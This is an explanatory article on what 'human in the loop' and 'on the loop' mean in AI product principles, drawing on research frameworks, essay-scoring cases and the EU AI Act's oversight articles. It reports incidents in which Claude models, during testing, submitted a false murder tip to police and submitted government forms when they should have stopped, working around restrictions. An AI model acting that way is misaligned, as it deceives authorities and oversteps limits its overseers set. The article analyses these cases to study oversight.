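# Human-in-the-loop oversight requirements in AI product principles

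## Where the demand for a human in the loop comes from

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people supervise an AI system and have the job of preventing or reducing harm from it. Companies, governments and campaign groups often ask for it using engineering terms. They want a person "in the loop", meaning that the system's output cannot take effect until someone acts, or at least "on the loop", meaning that the system acts by default but someone can watch, stop or correct it. Neither term specifies who that person is.

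Several US testing programmes use software to score schoolchildren's essays, and they involve people at different stages. Some people work before the software scores anything. Developers calibrate these scoring engines, question by question, on thousands of responses that human scorers have already marked, according to a memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019). Other people score alongside the software. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how the company behind the ACT, a college admissions test, has its engine supply one of an essay's two rater scores.

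In Texas, the engine scores answers first, and the Texas Education Agency then sends at least a quarter of them to human scorers. Answers the engine scores with low confidence also go to people. This seems sensible, since the agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* found that the engine performed poorly on them. Classroom teachers can also make the final decision. Education Week (2025) described two English teachers, one in Missouri and one in Ohio, who use AI tools to help with feedback on pupils' writing but review the comments or decide the score themselves.

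In Massachusetts, the engine scores the essays in the state tests first, and people then rescore 10% of them as a comparison. An error got past this check in 2025. Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) that a technical fault had given about 1,400 of 750,000 essays the wrong scores. A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some pupils' scores did not fit their essays and told the principal. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, the district's assistant superintendent, rescored one essay from zero to six out of seven. If the state drew its 10% at random, roughly 140 of the misscored essays should also have had a human score. But the education department said it learned of the fault during the period when districts can query preliminary results.

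Oversight did not simply fail here, because the state releases preliminary results so that districts can object, and it had fixed the problem by early August, before families usually see full reports. But there are at least three defensible answers to whether there was "a human in the loop", depending on whether the phrase refers to the people who marked the sample essays, the second scorers or the teacher in Lowell.

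### Five roles

Naming the people and organisations around a product clears up some of the confusion. The *provider* is the organisation that builds and supplies the system, and the *deployer* is the one that uses it under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes both terms from the European Union's AI Act. The *user* is whoever operates the product. The *overseer* is the person assigned to supervise it, who may or may not be the user. The *affected person* is someone the system makes decisions about or whom its output affects.

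In the Massachusetts tests, the state education department is the deployer, and its testing contractor, Cognia, is the closest to a provider. The second scorers are overseers, at least for the sample they see, and the pupil is the affected person. The Lowell teacher doesn't fit neatly into any of these roles.

Baum and Laux point out that computer scientists use "human-in-the-loop" both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. A provider can therefore truthfully advertise a human in the loop when the only humans involved were labellers who finished before the product shipped, and a school that buys the product may wrongly assume that a teacher checks every score.

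One person can also hold two conflicting roles. A teacher with an AI feedback tool is its user, because they want the marking done, and its overseer, because nobody else is likely to catch a bad comment. Baum and Laux regard this as workable but risky. When the process can't run without the overseer's action, this creates conflicts of interest and a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. One of their remedies is to have a separate person, further from the daily work, look for patterns across many decisions. A head of department who re-marked a few essays each term without seeing the tool's scores would roughly fill this role.

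Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, also see the roles of user and overseer merge in AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction. Agents ask their users to approve actions as they go, and chatbot companies tell users to check the answers. This leaves almost all oversight to users, although most products give them hardly any means of doing it well. The people a system makes decisions about, such as the pupil with the zero, tend to be overlooked. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, remark that such people are rarely described as "in the loop".

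### Aircraft, weapons and labelled data

Mitchell and colleagues trace today's muddled usage of "human in the loop" to separate lineages in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning, and the person has a different job in each.

*Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes a starting point in the mid-twentieth century, when engineers wrote the logic of automated machinery in advance and operators watched it run. An operator who disliked what was happening could change the code or physically step in. This arrangement suited machines whose workings a person could follow. The loop is an engineer's diagram, and Wilson and colleagues find one of the earliest in work by the engineer Thomas Sheridan and co-authors on the remote supervision of machines. In it, sensors feed a controller, the controller drives actuators, the actuators change something in the world, and the sensors detect the change.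 A wider circuit lets a person monitor, operate or reprogram the controller, which puts that person literally "in the loop".

Aviation researchers applied similar ideas to pilots and their automated systems, and in their work being "in the loop" also came to mean knowing what the aircraft is doing. But a person in a control loop has to act on what they learn, whereas someone kept in the loop by a friend is given news and normally isn't expected to act on it.

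Wilson and colleagues think that people who write about AI shift from one sense to the other. They also argue that most decision systems contain no loop, because the decision does not affect the source of the information. Scoring an essay, for instance, does not change the essay. This seems right for one-off decisions but is less convincing for AI agents, which act, read the result and act again.

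The debate on autonomous weapons made the distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop familiar. *Losing Humanity* (2012), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, divided robotic weapons into these three categories, which were already in common use. An in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. An on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without human input.

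Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if a person was nominally on the loop but supervised it too little to make a difference. Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer whom the group cited, favoured such weapons but agreed on this point, writing that oversight would "not be effective if the human operator were merely a rubber stamp".

In the same month, the US Department of Defense issued a directive that Human Rights Watch (2013) read as requiring, for the time being, a person in the loop for decisions about lethal force. The group called it the first policy any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The department used its own terms, so a Human Rights Watch (2013) briefing matched the group's on-the-loop weapon to the department's "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

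In this tradition, the person is there both to authorise the action and to answer for what happens. Human Rights Watch worried that if a robot chose its own target, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, the programmer or the manufacturer liable, and pointless to punish the robot.

Machine learning researchers used "human in the loop" in a more modest sense. In active learning, a program repeatedly asks a person to label the examples it is least certain about, and learns from the answers. Wilson and colleagues grant that this is a genuine loop, since the labels from one round shape the next. But its purpose is to improve the model, and they stress that nobody designed it as oversight. The people who marked thousands of sample essays taught a scoring engine what a six-point essay looks like, but they could not stop it from giving one a zero.

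Mitchell and colleagues argue that one person now does all of these jobs. Someone who runs an AI agent has to prevent unintended harm, like a pilot, and authorise consequential actions, like a weapons operator. The company may also use their approvals and corrections for further training, as it would use an annotator's labels.

### How the demand entered AI principles

Starting in the second half of the 2010s, companies, governments and civil-society groups published lists of principles for AI, and human control became a common one. In *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center compared 36 of these documents and found some form of human control in about two-thirds of them and fairness in all 36.

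Policy documents also took up the idea. Wilson and colleagues cite the British government's 2023 white paper on AI, whose case studies contrast a chatbot that needs little human oversight with a healthcare triage system that makes recommendations to a person. They also cite the UK data-protection regulator's guidance that human input into a decision must be "meaningful". The EU AI Act (2024) makes effective oversight of high-risk systems a legal requirement.

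Mitchell and colleagues summarise Anthropic's framework for agents as emphasising user control, with the user giving instructions at the start and the agent later checking back on its own initiative. Salesforce and Amazon Web Services set out roles for the human in the loop, but in Mitchell and colleagues' view neither company deals with how people behave during long stretches of supervision. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by the Prime Minister's Office on 30 November 2026, the British prime minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. As a first guardrail, he proposed that people be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in.

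Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a person in the loop is the current default, but widely expected a shift to a person on the loop, whose role is to step in. One interviewee, speaking of the energy industry, wanted humans always in the loop at first, and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human". A defence-surveillance project was unusual because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal decisions however capable the technology becomes. An organisation could therefore sincerely keep a promise of "humans in control" while giving up "a human in the loop".

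The phrase has also spread because human involvement can exempt a system from some legal rules. Some protections in EU data-protection law apply only to decisions made solely by automated means, and a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues see the liability exclusion as a reason for companies to claim a human in the loop while leaving that person's part in the decision vague.

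### Principle, review question, design standard

A *principle* is a general statement of what an AI product should do or respect, such as "Humans stay in control." A *review question* is what an assessor asks to judge whether a particular product follows the principle. A *design standard* is a requirement specific enough for a team to build to and for someone else to check.

For an essay-scoring tool, the principle might be that people keep control over judgments about children's work. An assessor could ask whether a teacher can change a score before it counts, and whether the teacher can see the essay while doing so. A matching standard might require the product to hold back every score until a teacher has opened the essay and confirmed or changed the score, and to record any changes. Testing programmes already have similar but less demanding requirements. For example, an outsider could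 check whether Texas sends 25% of its answers to human scorers.

Common Sense Media (2023), a US nonprofit that reviews products for families, phrased its principle as a question about keeping humans, and adults in particular, in the loop. One of its later lists phrases the principle as a statement.

A standard can also be checkable and still fall short of the principle behind it. In Massachusetts, people gave a second score to 10% of the machine-scored essays, and a pupil still got a zero for an essay worth six. Crocker-Roberge said afterwards that the ratio of machine to human scoring might not yet be enough for the accuracy that high-stakes results need. Choosing a better ratio would first require deciding which errors the second scorers should catch. A modest sample may reveal a fault that shifts thousands of scores at once, but a person will find a single essay that the engine got badly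 wrong only by reading that essay.

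## What separates "in the loop" from "on the loop"

A school that has a teacher read every machine-scored essay can organise the work in two ways. The scoring tool could hold back each score until the teacher confirms it, or it could release the scores straight away and let the teacher change any that look wrong. The teacher does the same reading either way, but if they are off sick for a week, pupils get no scores under the first arrangement and unchecked scores under the second.

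Baum and Laux define "in the loop" and "on the loop" by this difference. They think the loop metaphor obscures more than it reveals, because a person's closeness to a system is a poor guide to whether the system can run without them. They ask instead what would happen if the person contributed nothing. They also limit the question to systems in operation, so the people who marked sample essays before launch are neither in nor on the loop.

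### A gate and a switch

A person is in the loop of a decision process if and only if the process cannot effectively produce an output without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux compare that contribution to a gate. The definition includes "effectively" because a tool may compute a score and show it to a teacher before the score counts for anything. The teacher is still in the loop as long as the score can't count until they act. A person who is merely consulted is not in the loop, such as a teacher whose school emails them for comments but publishes the scores whether or not they reply.

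A person H is on the loop of a process P if P always produces an output when nobody outside the process intervenes, which Baum and Laux call the default, and H could intervene to prevent, change or override that output, or to alter P itself. Baum and Laux compare H to a switch, since P runs without H but H can redirect it. Both definitions use "decision" loosely to cover predictions, recommendations and generated content, as well as outputs that trigger an action.

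These definitions describe how a process is set up, regardless of what happens in a particular case. Suppose a teacher on the loop changes a score from zero to six. That six depended on the teacher, just as it would have if the teacher were in the loop. The difference is that the scores the teacher left alone would have gone out even if the teacher had done nothing.

A teacher can provide useful oversight even when leaving a score unchanged. If the teacher checked the score and was ready to correct it, a bad score would not have got through. Baum and Laux say that this kind of watchful inaction makes up much of effective oversight. It leaves no trace in the output, so an outsider can't easily tell it from neglect.

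An older approach ranks these arrangements by how much authority the machine has. Thomas Sheridan, the engineer behind one of the earliest loop diagrams, published an influential scale of this kind with Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens in 2000. At level 5, in the wording Baum and Laux quote, the computer "executes that suggestion if the human approves". At level 6, the computer acts unless the person stops it within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, but Baum and Laux see it as a fundamental change in the person's role, from approving actions to stopping them.

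In a level 5 refund system, a clerk must approve each refund on screen before the system sends it. At level 6, the system sends the refund unless the clerk cancels it within 30 seconds. The two screens might look almost identical, and an attentive clerk has about the same power over each refund in either system. But if the clerk is away, the level 6 system still sends every refund, while the level 5 system sends none.

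Level 5 isn't necessarily safer. A two-week veto period with a careful reviewer is probably a better check than an approval button that someone presses 300 times a day, and Baum and Laux agree that a good switch can be better than a perfunctory approval gate. But the two arrangements tend to fail differently. If an approver is missing, work piles up and someone complains, whereas if a supervisor on the loop is missing, the work continues and it may be a long time before anyone notices. Approvers with a backlog are also tempted to stop reading what they approve, a problem known as approval fatigue.

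### Live, afterwards and in advance

Baum and Laux distinguish three kinds of on-the-loop oversight by when the person can act. In *synchronous* oversight, someone watches the system run and can step in immediately, like an operator following a fleet of warehouse robots on a dashboard. In *asynchronous* oversight, someone reviews what the system has already done, perhaps through daily logs or weekly audits, and can correct only what it does next. In *anticipatory* oversight, someone sets limits before the system acts and revises them based on the results.

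Review is live if the person can intervene before the particular output takes effect, no matter how many hours pass, and after-the-fact otherwise. Baum and Laux class review as synchronous, just slow, when an agency holds a week's decisions and releases them only after someone has reviewed the batch. By this test, the Lowell teacher who spotted the wrong essay scores was doing live oversight if a score takes effect when families receive the final report, but after-the-fact review if it takes effect when the state releases preliminary results to districts.

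In 2026, after-the-fact review came much too late to stop an AI model from submitting a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working through an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out, as Fortune reported in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One page belonged to a police website that collects information from the public about unsolved murders. Claude filled in the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

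The tip went to spam and never reached homicide investigators. Police officials did not explain why, so it is unclear whether a person or a filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. It shut down the testing process and added a validation step for future tests, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

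This was asynchronous oversight in the strict sense. Anthropic's staff could change the test, but the tip had been in the police department's records since July. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic says that the cases of this sort it has identified had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair here, since the message went to spam. But the review took ten weeks to find the error, and the same process could have repeated it during that time.

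Anthropic had also set limits in advance, instructing Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. The instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, as quoted by ABC News. They didn't cover a false witness statement, which isn't destructive in the way that deleting a record is. Anticipatory oversight is characteristically weak in this way because a limit set beforehand covers only what its author thought of or happened to word broadly enough to include, whereas a live supervisor can react to something nobody foresaw.

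Because all design limits what a product can later do, Baum and Laux set three conditions to distinguish anticipatory oversight from ordinary design. The person must set the limits while the provider has the system in service, aim them at a particular use, and be able to inspect the results and revise the limits. Anthropic's instructions arguably meet these conditions, although the system was being tested rather than sold, because they governed one live process and the company could tighten them. Anthropic has since tightened them by cutting off Claude's internet access in all internal testing until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour, according to The Straits Times.

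Baum and Laux expect anticipatory oversight to matter more as AI agents spread, since agents may act too fast, too opaquely and on too large a scale for people to review each action. That is plausible, but the Philadelphia case suggests that advance limits also need fairly quick after-the-fact review, because otherwise nobody learns what the limits fail to cover.

### Judging with the machine or through it

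Two people can hold the same position in a process but reach their judgments in different ways, so Baum and Laux add a second dimension. Human and machine are *complementary* if the person could in principle form the same judgment by independent means. They are *hybrid* if the person's judgment depends on how the machine represents the situation and could not have the same content without it.

In a complementary arrangement, for example, a radiologist reads a mammogram, considers the patient's history and also looks at what an AI system has flagged. In a hybrid arrangement, a surgeon might operate with an augmented-reality display that projects images of hidden structures and AI-labelled tissue into their field of view, showing boundaries they could not otherwise see.

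A person in the loop or on the loop can either judge independently or rely on the machine to form their judgment, which gives four combinations. The surgeon is in the loop and relies on the machine. A judge who weighs a software-generated risk score alongside their own legal reasoning is in the loop and judges independently. The warehouse operator is on the loop and judges independently, using camera feeds and a knowledge of logistics.

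The most worrying combination is a person on the loop whose judgement is shaped by the machine they supervise. Baum and Laux's example is a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. The system raises alerts by itself, and the clinician can override its priorities or adjust its alarm thresholds. After long use, the clinician has learned to recognise a deteriorating patient partly from the system's predictions. They can still disagree with a particular alert, but if the system consistently misses some pattern of decline, they may have learned to miss it too.

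The judge is a weaker example of independence than Baum and Laux suggest. They class the judge as independent because the judge's reasoning is separate from the score, but they also cite experiments by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic risk assessments systematically altered people's decisions, and sometimes made them worse or less fair. Someone who could have reached a judgment alone may not have done so after seeing the score. Baum and Laux acknowledge that the distinction is a matter of degree and should be measured experimentally. For a product team, it probably matters a good deal whether a teacher reads the essay before or after seeing the machine's score.

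### One person in two roles

Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor an AI system and intervene when necessary, so as to substantially reduce its risks. They argue that oversight is therefore always an on-the-loop role. Many people would find this backwards, because in everyday usage the most obvious overseer is the person who must approve each output.

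They reason that an approver is part of the process, because the approver's click moves it forward much as a result from software would. Overseeing the process means stepping back far enough to judge whether it is working properly, including whether the approvals are any good. The same person can do both jobs, and often does. For example, a driver who has to enter a destination before a self-driving car will move is in the loop for navigation. Once the car is on the road, the same driver is on the loop for driving, ready to take over if something goes wrong.

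The two jobs can conflict, as they do for the teacher with the AI feedback tool. Baum and Laux would have a separate reviewer look for patterns across many decisions, and someone else check that the organisation meets its legal and internal requirements.

Where no second person is available, Baum and Laux suggest that the product should flag when the user's judgment departs from an independent benchmark. A marking tool could, for example, mix in a few essays that experienced examiners have already scored and show the teacher any large difference. Baum and Laux don't claim that either remedy removes the conflict. A small school with one English teacher and no access to such essays could use neither remedy.

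### Four hard cases

For Baum and Laux, an official who must sign every benefit decision before it goes out is in the loop, even if the official signs the whole stack without reading it, because no decision can go out without a signature. The term doesn't imply that the official reviews the decisions, so an organisation can honestly report that a person approves every decision when nobody has examined any of them. If the system treated an unsigned decision as approved after 24 hours, the official would be on the loop. If the official wrote a script to sign everything, no person would be in the loop.

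Baum and Laux mention a manager who may override a hiring score, but they don't work through the example. Whether that manager is in the loop or on the loop depends on what happens by default. Suppose the software rejects everyone below a certain score unless the manager steps in, and invites the others to interview only if the manager agrees. The manager is then in the loop for invitations and on the loop for rejections. If the manager sees only the shortlist, they can't reverse a rejection, so they are not even on the loop for rejections. The company could still truthfully say that a person approves every interview, but that approval would not help applicants the software had rejected.

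Baum and Laux work through the example of a car that asks before changing lanes and brakes by itself. The driver is in the loop for lane changes, because the car waits for confirmation. They are on the loop for the choice of route, because the car picks a way around traffic unless they override it. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to correct, so live oversight of it is impossible. If the driver can adjust how sensitive the brakes are, perhaps within a range set by law, they have anticipatory oversight of braking. Otherwise, they have no part in overseeing it.

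A coding agent might read files and run tests freely but ask before it deletes anything. Its user is in the loop for deletions and, while watching, on the loop for everything else. If the request includes an option to always allow that kind of command, one click replaces case-by-case approval with a limit set in advance, and the user may think of it as just another approval.

The user is a gate only if the software around the agent blocks the command until permission is given. An agent that merely has an instruction to stop and ask might go ahead anyway. Fortune described a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping before submission. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. A permission request that such an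 agent can work around does not put anyone in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition.

### "In command" and "over the loop"

The AI Forum's *Define Human Oversight Points*, guidance from New Zealand, divides oversight differently, into three models. With a human in the loop, a person may need to approve each decision before anyone acts on it. With a human on the loop, people monitor the system's behaviour and outputs in real time. With a human "in command", people shape how the organisation uses and evaluates the system over time, considering its overall goals and its effects on society.

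"In the loop" means much the same in the AI Forum's scheme as it does for Baum and Laux, but "on the loop" is narrower because it covers only live monitoring. A company that audited its system's logs every month would be on the loop for Baum and Laux. In the AI Forum's scheme, it would have to count as being in command, if it counted as anything. "In command" also covers matters that Baum and Laux leave aside, such as whether the system serves a worthwhile purpose. This is useful because careful checking cannot fix a system that the organisation should not be using. But the term is vague about what anyone can do to a particular output, so a board of directors could be in command of a hiring tool without being able to reverse an individual rejection.

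The meaning of "over the loop" is less settled. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a government guide for companies first published in 2019, uses it for someone who supervises a system and can take over when something unexpected happens, which is the same as on-the-loop oversight. But "over" could also suggest a manager or regulator who sets policy from further away, so a product document that uses the phrase needs to state what the person can stop and when.

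### Which process counts as the decision

The main difficulty with Baum and Laux's definitions is that every label depends on what counts as the process. The coding agent's user is on the loop if the process is a single file edit, but in the loop if the process is the whole job and no edits reach the finished product until the user approves them. Both labels accurately describe the same behavior by the agent and the user.

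Baum and Laux acknowledge this, and respond by splitting the system into parts and giving the person a role in each, as they do with the car. This works well for analysis because it replaces the question of whether there is a human in the loop with several that have definite answers. But they offer no rule for choosing the parts, so a provider can pick the one that sounds best, which for the hiring company would be invitations.

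Dividing an AI system's work into stages helps somewhat to separate the two. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026) separate prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and distinguish a model's output from an agent's decision and the agent's action. A person might have to approve one stage and have no role in the others. But the stages can be hard to tell apart. Baum and Laux cite a ruling by the EU's highest court about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, though the lender who later reads the score may consider it only an input.

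A sensible way to choose is to ask which output changes something for the affected person. For a job applicant that would be the rejection, and for a pupil it would be the score on the final report. In Philadelphia it was the submitted form, since nothing Claude drafted could have misled the police until it was sent. The answer isn't always obvious, but this test at least keeps a provider from pointing to a step that the affected person would never care about.

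Some processes fit neither definition as a whole. In Texas, the scoring engine sends answers it scores with low confidence to people, and most answers never reach a person. If the answers sent to people can't get a final score until someone marks them, human scorers are not in the loop for the whole test, because most scores are produced without them. They are not on the loop either, because some scores require a person. If any of several scorers could mark the same answer, "the human" also has to mean a job rather than an individual. An accurate description would label each group of answers separately and give its share of the total.

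## What makes oversight effective, and what the law asks

An official who signs a stack of benefit decisions without reading them is in the loop but protects nobody. Researchers have tried to work out what such an official lacks, and lawmakers in the EU and Britain have written different tests for oversight. The EU's AI Act deals with what an overseer is able to do, while data-protection law deals with whether a person really took part in the decision.

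### Four conditions

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, an overseer is effective, meaning able to reduce risk reliably, if and only if the person has causal power (some action would avert the harm), self-control (the person can carry it out), epistemic access (the person knows that the risk is there and what would help) and fitting intentions (the person wants to help).

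*Causal power* means being able to make a real difference to the system or its effects. An overseer whose stop button is broken, or whose objections the organisation routinely ignores, has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. How much power is enough depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a stop button, but staff using software that ranks university applicants may only need to be able to disregard the ranking and report faults to the provider.

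*Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each possible intervention would achieve. For example, a teacher who has full power to change a machine's score for an essay but can't see the essay has no way of telling when to change the score.

*Self-control* means being able to choose any available course of action and follow it through. It fails when someone supervising a fleet of self-driving vehicles has so little to do that any normal person's mind would wander, which need not be the overseer's fault.

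*Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. In Sterz and colleagues' example, a racist who oversees a university admissions system overrides it whenever it ranks people of colour highly. This oversight makes things worse even if the overseer is powerful, well informed and alert.

Sterz and colleagues hold that anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is also morally responsible for the outcome. They therefore summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. It would follow that an organisation can't fairly blame an overseer it gave no real power or information. Overseers seem to sense when they lack these. *Don't blame me* (2026) found in an experiment involving a drone crash that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between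 themselves and the crash. A court might assign responsibility differently, and Sterz and colleagues warn against reading their definition as an account of legal responsibility.

The definition depends heavily on the word "sufficient", which qualifies both the overseer's power and their knowledge. Sterz and colleagues say this vagueness is deliberate, because an arrangement that is adequate in one setting can be hopeless in another. They also treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and don't specify how much a given setting needs. Two assessors could accept all four conditions and still disagree about whether a loan officer with four minutes per file meets them. The conditions are therefore probably more useful for identifying inadequate oversight than for certifying that oversight is effective.

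For that diagnosis, Sterz and colleagues list factors that help or hinder overseers. Time pressure can undermine their knowledge and, if they have only a split second to override the system, their power. Conflicting roles can undermine their intentions. For example, a recruiter may have to invite only the best candidates and also keep the software fair. These duties conflict if the only way to fix an unfair shortlist is to invite people who look weaker on paper.

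Accountability may make overseers pay closer attention, but an overseer who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding. A product team could easily create this problem by requiring a comment when someone clicks "reject" but not when they click "accept". Good intentions are the hardest condition to design for. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) says that designers may be unable to stop people with bad or conflicting motives, but suggests that satisfying, motivating work makes good intentions more likely.

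### The Dagstuhl framework

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task to an acceptable level. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. The paper's framework came out of a week-long meeting of researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, in the summer of 2025.

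"Deliberate" means that an organisation has to give someone the job of oversight, train them and fit the role into its structure. The Lowell teacher who noticed the wrong essay scores was not doing oversight by this definition, although she did more good than the people who were doing it. That seems sensible, because a testing programme can't claim credit for one teacher happening to know her pupils' writing.

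Sterz and colleagues judge an overseer by the four conditions. Gaube and colleagues instead judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and they describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. At a minimum, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. A more capable overseer also spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. The most ambitious goal is for person and system together to do better than either would alone, which requires the overseer to keep good outputs as well as correct bad ones.

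The framework separates the *task layer*, where people and software do the work, from the *oversight layer*, which monitors that work. Gaube and colleagues illustrate this with software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head. The radiologist who uses the software to make a diagnosis belongs to the task layer, while a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy belong to the oversight layer. The layers describe roles, so a radiologist who overrides a wrong result and reports a pattern of such errors is working in both.

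Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight often needs at least three layers. Real-time overseers correct individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic overseers look at many cases together and can have the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance overseers enforce legal and contractual duties. A real-time overseer could do everything right and still miss a bias against one group of patients, because the bias may not be visible in any single scan.

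Oversight at each layer consists of monitoring and intervening. Monitoring succeeds if the relevant warning signs are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. Intervening requires an action that is feasible at the time and someone with the authority, skill and willingness to take it. For example, an overseer may have the authority to halt a hospital's scanning software, but doing so may be a poor option at three in the morning with patients waiting.

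The seminar's participants turned these ideas into a template for organisations to fill in, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring exercise, they named two overseers and found that each might leave the checking to the other. The exercises are useful, but they test only whether the template helps people think. Gaube and colleagues don't show that organisations using it suffer fewer harms. The framework's agreement with the four conditions isn't independent support either, since Kevin Baum and Markus Langer helped write both papers.

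Gaube and colleagues' most serious warning is about an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to prevent it.

### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act's oversight rules cover two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including some in education, hiring and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online copy of the official text as it stood on 27 July 2026, begins by requiring providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

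Under the second paragraph, oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, both when the system is used as intended and when it is misused in ways the provider could reasonably foresee. Oversight matters most where risks remain despite the Act's other requirements, such as those on testing, data quality and accuracy.

Under the third paragraph, oversight measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of its use. The provider can build measures into the product, if technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of an essay-scoring tool might build in a screen that shows the essay next to the score, and instruct schools to have a teacher re-mark a sample each month. The provider has to work out both kinds of measures before the product goes on sale.

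The fourth paragraph lists what the provider must enable overseers to do. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to decide not to use the system, to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a given product may not need every item.

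Sterz and colleagues compared this list with their own conditions, using a near-final version of the Act. The powers to override and to stop correspond to causal power and self-control, while understanding and interpretation correspond to epistemic access. The condition of fitting intentions has almost no equivalent, because the law deals with what people do. However, the Act's penalties give organisations a reason to want oversight to work.

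The list also mentions the system's output but, oddly, not its input, although an overseer often can't judge one without the other. It names automation bias but not exhaustion or other biases. Sterz and colleagues conclude that the list is a loose collection of items that seemed useful during the legislative process, and that courts will have to decide what "effective" means in particular cases. European standards bodies are meant to fill in some of the detail.

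In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), Andreas Bauer, who runs a compliance firm, emphasises that Article 14 requires people who are able to oversee a system, not just people who are present. Bauer reports that the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk likewise don't let a provider get a system out of the high-risk class by adding a person who is unable to overturn its output. But Bauer points out that a regulator can't easily see whether someone is able to oversee a system. It can see that a company appointed and trained someone, which is weak evidence that the person could catch a mistake.

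*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well overseers perform. Checklists will probably be the usual method because they are much cheaper, but a company could pass one even if its overseer has never overridden the AI system.

### Two people for a face match

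The fifth paragraph of Article 14 sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd and matches it to a name in a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks matter because a second person who has seen the first one's answer may simply agree with it.

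This rule is a gate in Baum and Laux's sense, while the rest of Article 14 allows a person on the loop. Lawmakers reserved the stricter requirement for a case where a mistake could lead to an uninvolved person being arrested.

The two-person rule has a large exception. It doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match would do some of the most damage in these settings, so the rule's value depends heavily on how many countries use the exception. Where they do, the other paragraphs of Article 14 still apply.

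### What the deployer has to do

Even a well-designed product may not be overseen well if the overseer is untrained, so deployers have their own duties, which the European Commission's *Article 26* page lists. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Otherwise, they may organise their staff as they like, as long as they carry out the measures the provider has identified.

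The text doesn't mention time. A bank could appoint a well-trained loan officer with full authority to overrule the software, then give them more files than one person could review. The phrase "necessary support" might forbid this, but the bank could argue that it means only training materials and a helpdesk.

Deployers must also monitor the system in use and keep its automatic logs for at least six months, to the extent they control them. If they have reason to think normal use may create a risk of the kind the Act covers, they must suspend the system and tell the provider and the authorities. When a system listed in Annex III makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people that it is using the system. This gives someone like the Massachusetts pupil a reason to ask questions, but only after somebody has chosen to use the software.

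### When the duties begin

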